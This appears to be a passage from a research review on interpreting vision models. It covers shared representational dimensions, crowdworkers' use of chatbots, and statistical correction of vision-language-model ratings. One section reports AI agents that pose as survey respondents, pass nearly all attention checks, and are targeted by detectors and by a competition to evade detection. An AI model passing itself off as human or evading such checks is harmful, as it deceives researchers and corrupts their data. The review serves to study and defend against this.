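In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) looked for dimensions that recur across 162 vision models. They calculated a table of each model's similarities between 22,248 THINGS photographs and split each table into 50 non-negative dimensions, giving 8,100 in total. For each dimension, they found the closest counterpart in every other model and averaged how well they matched, on a scale where 0 is a chance match and 1 is a perfect one. The most widely shared dimension scored 0.54, while repeated runs on the same model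 typically reached about 0.84.

Online raters looked at the 64 highest-weighted images for each of 1,059 representative dimensions and said whether the images had a common concept, a common visual appearance, both or neither. The majority answer was "neither" for 78% of the least shared dimensions and 4% of the most shared.

The dimensions that raters couldn't interpret still mattered. The researchers measured each dimension's importance by removing it and checking how much worse the remaining dimensions reproduced the model's similarity table. A dimension's importance had almost no relationship with how widely it was shared (a correlation of 0.01). Describing only the dimensions that people can name would therefore leave out much of what determines the models' similarity tables.

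The more widely shared dimensions predicted human choices slightly better. The more shared half of a model's dimensions predicted 42% of choices and the less shared half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. Both halves scored well below the noise ceiling, perhaps partly because the researchers didn't reweight the dimensions to fit people's choices.

"Neither" is also a judgement about 64 extreme images, and individual raters agreed with the majority only about two-thirds of the time. A dimension judged "neither" might respond to two unrelated things that raters would recognise if they saw them separately. It might also be a product of chance, or a consistent pattern that people have no word for.

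### Separating new structure from mixtures and noise

Researchers can detect noise by repeating the analysis. For VGG-16, Mahner and colleagues fitted the dimensions 32 times from different random starting points. They used half of the objects to find each dimension's closest match in the other runs, then measured the correlation on the remaining half. Using the same objects for both steps would have exaggerated the agreement, because the best of about 70 candidates will match partly by luck.

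Repeated fitting can't detect chance patterns that the network learned from its training data, because they appear in every run. The researcher should also retrain the network on different images and check whether the dimension returns. If networks trained for a different task lack the dimension, that proves little, because a network that predicts detention may need dimensions that one trained to recognise furniture doesn't.

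To detect a mixture, the researcher can have raters score the images for known cues and test how well these scores predict the dimension's weights, allowing for noise in the labels. The researcher can also sort the highest-weighted images into clusters and have raters name each cluster separately. A third method is to vary the instructions. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* collected separate odd-one-out judgements of 190 objects for their appearance, their concept and the contexts in which they occur. A dimension that combines two of these should be partly related to both corresponding sets of judgements.

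A final experiment can test whether people can see the pattern without a name for it. Raters would see pairs of new images that match on every known cue but differ in their weight on the unnamed dimension. They would guess which image has the higher weight and then learn the answer. If 20 raters each judged 40 pairs after some practice, the standard error would be about 1.8 percentage points, so 60% accuracy would be clearly above chance.

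| Explanation | After retraining on new data | After controlling for known cues | Accuracy on matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Disappears | Remains | About 50% |
| Mixture of known cues | Returns | Mostly disappears | About 50% |
| New structure | Returns | Remains | Above 50% if people can see it |

An artefact, such as a difference between two cameras, could produce the same results as new structure, so the researcher would still have to check for artefacts. Accuracy near 50% wouldn't rule out new structure either, because the pattern may be too subtle for people to see or learn from 40 pairs.

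Ludwig and Mullainathan didn't collect similarity judgements, but other researchers could do so for their mug shots. The 9,604 validation photographs form about 148 billion triples, so raters could judge only a small sample. Most triples should show people of the same gender and race, or raters would base many of their choices on those two traits. The network also learned to predict gender, race and age, so some of its dimensions may have nothing to do with detention. Researchers would have to check which dimensions predict the detention score before asking raters to interpret them.

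## When AI systems supply the judgements

The methods described so far assume that a label from a crowdsourcing platform comes from a person. But workers can now ask a chatbot for the answer, and automated accounts can pose as workers. Researchers can also use a vision-language model instead of workers to rate the images.

### Workers who use chatbots

Most of the evidence on workers' use of AI comes from writing tasks. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise abstracts of medical papers. They trained a classifier to distinguish human summaries from ChatGPT's, and applied it to these workers' summaries. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task on Prolific. They asked some workers not to use AI, and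 made copying harder by showing the text as an image or disabling copy and paste.

Later studies looked for signs of AI use in how people entered their answers. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and flagged participants who repeatedly copied and pasted text or admitted to using AI. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, looked for answers with too few keystrokes for their length.

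In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) observed AI use more directly. They obtained the chat histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and compared the times of the chats with those of the workers' tasks.

| Source | Task | Platform and date | Sample | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Summaries | Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | 46 summaries | 33–46% |
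| Veselovsky and colleagues | Summaries | Prolific, July 2023 | 720 workers | 28% without restrictions, 16% with the strictest |
| Xu and Malkin | Survey | Mechanical Turk, mid-2025 | 49 people | 84% |
| Xu and Malkin | Survey | Prolific, mid-2025 | 50 people | 8% |
| Asher and colleagues | Open questions | Prolific, mid-2025 | 928 people | About 9% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | All kinds | Prolific, 2022–2026 | 712,930 submissions | 1% |

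The last figure is probably the lowest because it covers whatever studies the workers took part in, many of which gave them little reason to use a chatbot. It may be too low, since three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services, whose records the researchers didn't have, or too high, since all 408 were regular ChatGPT users. 5% of the workers produced 64% of the assisted submissions.

None of these studies measured image ratings separately. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 53% of assisted submissions, or about 0.5% of all submissions, involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Free descriptions are more at risk than ratings, because a worker who can rate a face in five seconds has little reason to upload it to a chatbot. The main mug-shot ratings are probably human, since Ludwig and Mullainathan had described them by 2023, when few chatbots could read images.

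Workers who use AI to write their text answers may also be careless with their ratings. Xu and Malkin found that 67% of the people they suspected of using AI answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others. They think some of the suspected AI users used it for the open questions and clicked through the rest.

If workers do copy ratings from a chatbot, the usual reliability check can make the data look better. Two human grooming ratings in the mug-shot study have a correlation of 0.14. Suppose that 30% of the ratings came from one model that always gives a photograph the same rating, and that its ratings correlate at 0.20 with a person's. If the model's ratings have the same mean and spread as people's, the correlation between two randomly chosen ratings would be

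0.7² × 0.14 + 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.3² × 1 = 0.24

Agreement rises because some pairs of ratings are copies of the same answer, so a researcher would need other evidence of AI use, such as records of pasting and switching between windows. Payment decisions currently do little to discourage AI use. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data, including all 60 from studies whose instructions clearly prohibited AI.

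### Automated accounts

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that completes surveys without human help. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, so passing such a check no longer shows that a respondent is human. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than maintaining an account on a platform that verifies identities and monitors behaviour across studies.

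Estimates of how common such accounts are differ widely. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected automated responses from 11–16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. The automated responses were poor, which suggests traditional scripts more than AI agents. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6% and 41% of respondents on seven platforms failed tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some who failed online may have been careless people, who are probably rarer in a supervised test.

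Prolific funded Gordon and colleagues' study and built the detector. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector recognised all 125 surveys completed by five known AI systems, but Westwood objects that outside researchers can't test it. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, also cites 100% accuracy in internal testing. CloudResearch claims 100% accuracy "under current conditions" and is backing a $50,000 competition to build an agent that evades detection. These results don't measure how many agents designed to avoid detection are already on the platforms.

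Using images instead of text doesn't keep agents out, because some of them work from screenshots. *Detecting Vision-Enabled AI Respondents in Behavioral Research Through Cognitive Traps* tested visual questions that are easy for people and hard for current models. The questions detected 97.1% of 526 agents, while traditional checks detected 2.3%. They also wrongly flagged 4.1% of respondents presumed to be human. At these rates, if 1% of a platform's respondents were agents, about four out of five flagged respondents would be people, so one failed question isn't enough reason to refuse payment.

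Response times are even weaker evidence. Some psychologists took unusual response times as a sign of bots, but *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* compared their data with results from a similar offline task and found the concern unfounded. The psychologists accepted that unusual response times were insufficient evidence of bots. However, in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they showed videos of bots completing three typical experiments.

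### Vision-language models as raters

A vision-language model can rate every image in a collection cheaply, but how closely its ratings match people's depends on what it is judging. When Oikarinen and colleagues tested SigLIP on visible things, it recognised half of the concepts almost perfectly and about a tenth hardly at all.

Models do worse at judging whether an image is persuasive. *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?* (2025) compared their yes-or-no answers with those of human annotators. GPT-5 was the most accurate, at 67.5%. It identified 97% of the cases that people found persuasive, but people agreed with only 47% of its "yes" answers. By our calculation from these figures, people answered "yes" in about 29% of cases and GPT-5 in about 60%, so always answering "no" would have been right about 71% of the time. GPT-5's accuracy fell to 60.7% when the researchers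 included cases on which people agreed less.

Models' impressions of faces show similar biases. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026) found that multimodal models systematically overrate attractiveness. Overrating every face by the same amount wouldn't change the slopes in a regression, but models also have a halo effect. In *Beauty and the Bias* (2025), attractiveness made three models significantly more likely to choose the favourable trait in 28, 32 and 33 of 33 pairs of opposites, such as "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy". People have a halo effect too, but a researcher can't assume that a model's is equally strong.

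The measured agreement also depends on how the researcher reads the model's answers. In an earlier benchmark of fine-grained facial emotions, models did not appear dependably better than random guessing. They had to write out their ratings, and one prompt required exactly 25 emotions for every face. Hallmen (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, found that reading the ratings from the text made the models look worse than they were, and that reading the answers differently could raise their agreement from below that of experts to above it. Because the ratings are noisy, higher agreement doesn't make the models better judges than the experts.

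Researchers would also like to automate scoring how interpretable a unit is. In the prediction task of Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, a unit's score was the share of correct answers from 30 people. A model could make the predictions instead, but researchers would have to check its scores against people's. At 80% accuracy, a human score based on 30 answers has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so even a perfect automated score wouldn't match it exactly.

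*A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) is an early comparison of how well people and a model identify emotions from partly hidden faces. Explanation methods determined which pixels stayed visible, and the choice of method clearly affected people's accuracy but had less effect on the model's. When more than 45% of the pixels were visible, people made no mistakes, while the model was right only about 60% of the time. Current models are much better at recognising emotions, but the explanations that help them could still differ from those that help people.

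*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) measured the interpretability of six vision models by having 377 people predict where the models' features would respond in new images and describe what the features represented. Interpretability didn't correlate with the models' performance on any benchmark the researchers examined. CLIP and SigLIP, which researchers often use to label other networks, were less interpretable than models of the same size trained on labelled images.

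### The circularity argument

Even when a vision-language model agrees with a network, people may not see what either responds to. The argument has three premises:

1. The vision-language model and the network being interpreted learned from similar data.
2. Models that learn from similar data come to share some cues and errors, including ones that people don't share.
3. Shared cues and errors make two models agree.

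It follows that their agreement isn't enough to show that people would give the same answer.

The first premise is only partly true of the mug-shot network. It was first trained on ImageNet photographs, which resemble the images a vision-language model learns from, but it learned about detention from one county's court records. The second is a matter of degree, since even the most widely shared dimension in Mahner and colleagues' comparison of 162 models matched only moderately well. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* argues that models' ratings of faces partly reflect how people have described similar faces in writing, so even agreement with human ratings doesn't show that a model perceives faces as people do.

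When a vision-language model supplies the ratings, errors it shares with the network being studied could hide a discovery. Suppose the network's score is the sum of a cue that people see, with a variance of 1, and an unrelated cue that they don't, with a variance of 0.5. Perfect human ratings of the visible cue would explain 1/1.5 = 67% of the variance in the score. If the vision-language model responded to both cues in the same proportions as the network, its ratings would explain 100%, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the network had learned only a familiar cue. Errors that the two models don't share act like noise in human labels and can instead make a familiar cue look new.

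### Correcting the model with a few hundred human labels

The usual reply to the circularity argument is that researchers can have people label a random sample of the images and use it to correct the model's ratings. Treating a model's labels as if they were observations can bias a regression, as *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) explains, but a human sample can remove this bias. The idea comes from survey sampling, where statisticians have long combined a small sample with predictions for a whole population (*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces the history). The current version, prediction-powered inference, dates from 2023. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula for an average:

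corrected average = λ × (model's average on images without human labels) + average of (human label − λ × model's label) on images with both

The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much the model's labels count. With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. With λ = 1, it is the model's average plus the average difference between people's labels and the model's. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ because the model makes the same errors, on average, in both groups of images.

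The same method works for a slope, which is also an average if we first standardise the prediction score. As an example with invented figures, suppose a vision-language model rates grooming in all 9,604 validation photographs, and people rate a random 400 of them. The slope is the change in the grooming rating for each standard deviation increase in the network's score.

| Photographs | Slope from model's ratings | Slope from human ratings |
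|---|---|---|
| 9,204 rated only by the model | −0.40 | – |
| 400 rated by both | −0.42 | −0.22 |

With λ = 1, the corrected slope is

−0.40 + (−0.22 + 0.42) = −0.20

The model had doubled the strength of the relationship, perhaps because it shares cues with the network, and the human sample reveals this.

The correction also makes the estimate more precise than the human sample alone. Suppose both kinds of rating have a standard deviation of 1 point and the differences between them have a standard deviation of 0.75. The human ratings alone give a standard error of 1/√400 = 0.050. The corrected estimate has a standard error of

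√(0.75²/400 + 1²/9,204) = 0.039

which is what human ratings of 660 photographs would give. With the best choice of λ, about 0.69, the equivalent rises to about 790.

The images that people label must be a random sample. If researchers send people only the difficult images, the model's average error on those images will differ from its error on the rest, and the correction will be wrong unless the researchers account for how they chose them. Most versions of the method also assume that the choice of images doesn't depend on earlier answers, though *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes some that relax this assumption.

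Noise in the human labels limits how much the model can help. If one human label has reliability r, adding model labels can give at most the precision of a human sample 1 / (1 − r) times as large, however many images the model rates.

| One human label for | Reliability | Most that 400 labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Skin tone | 0.765 | 1,702 |
| Trustworthiness (Kramer and colleagues' unfamiliar faces) | 0.46 | 741 |
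| Grooming | 0.14 | 465 |

The correction reproduces what people would have said about all the images, including their noise and shared biases, so a researcher who uses the labels as a control still has to deal with their unreliability. The human ratings must also come from humans. If a tenth of the 400 ratings came from the same model, the average correction would shrink by a tenth, from 0.20 to 0.18. Supervised or identity-checked raters are therefore worth paying for. In *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, Lin (2026) considers such settings less vulnerable to AI.

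### Which uses are defensible

A vision-language model can safely propose descriptions of a unit or a morphed pair, provided that people then test them on new images. A bad suggestion wastes some of their time but doesn't count as evidence. If a model proposed "well-groomed" for the mug shots, that wouldn't independently confirm the finding, because a recent model may have learned the description from Ludwig and Mullainathan's article.

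Models can also choose which images people see, because with importance sampling a poor choice makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

For easy attributes such as skin tone or the presence of glasses, a model can label the whole collection while people label a random sample to correct for the model's errors. These people shouldn't see the model's answers first, because they may simply accept them.

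A model's forecasts of detention can't replace human guesses, which are meant to capture what people know but can't put into words. A model might predict judges' decisions better than people do by using patterns that no person has noticed. Controlling for its forecasts would then treat those patterns as human knowledge and could remove the new patterns the researcher is looking for. Collecting a sample of human guesses would hardly help to correct the forecasts, because the guesses are so noisy. If their reliability were 0.02, which is consistent with the mug-shot data, 400 human guesses combined with any number of model forecasts would be no more informative than 408 human guesses alone.
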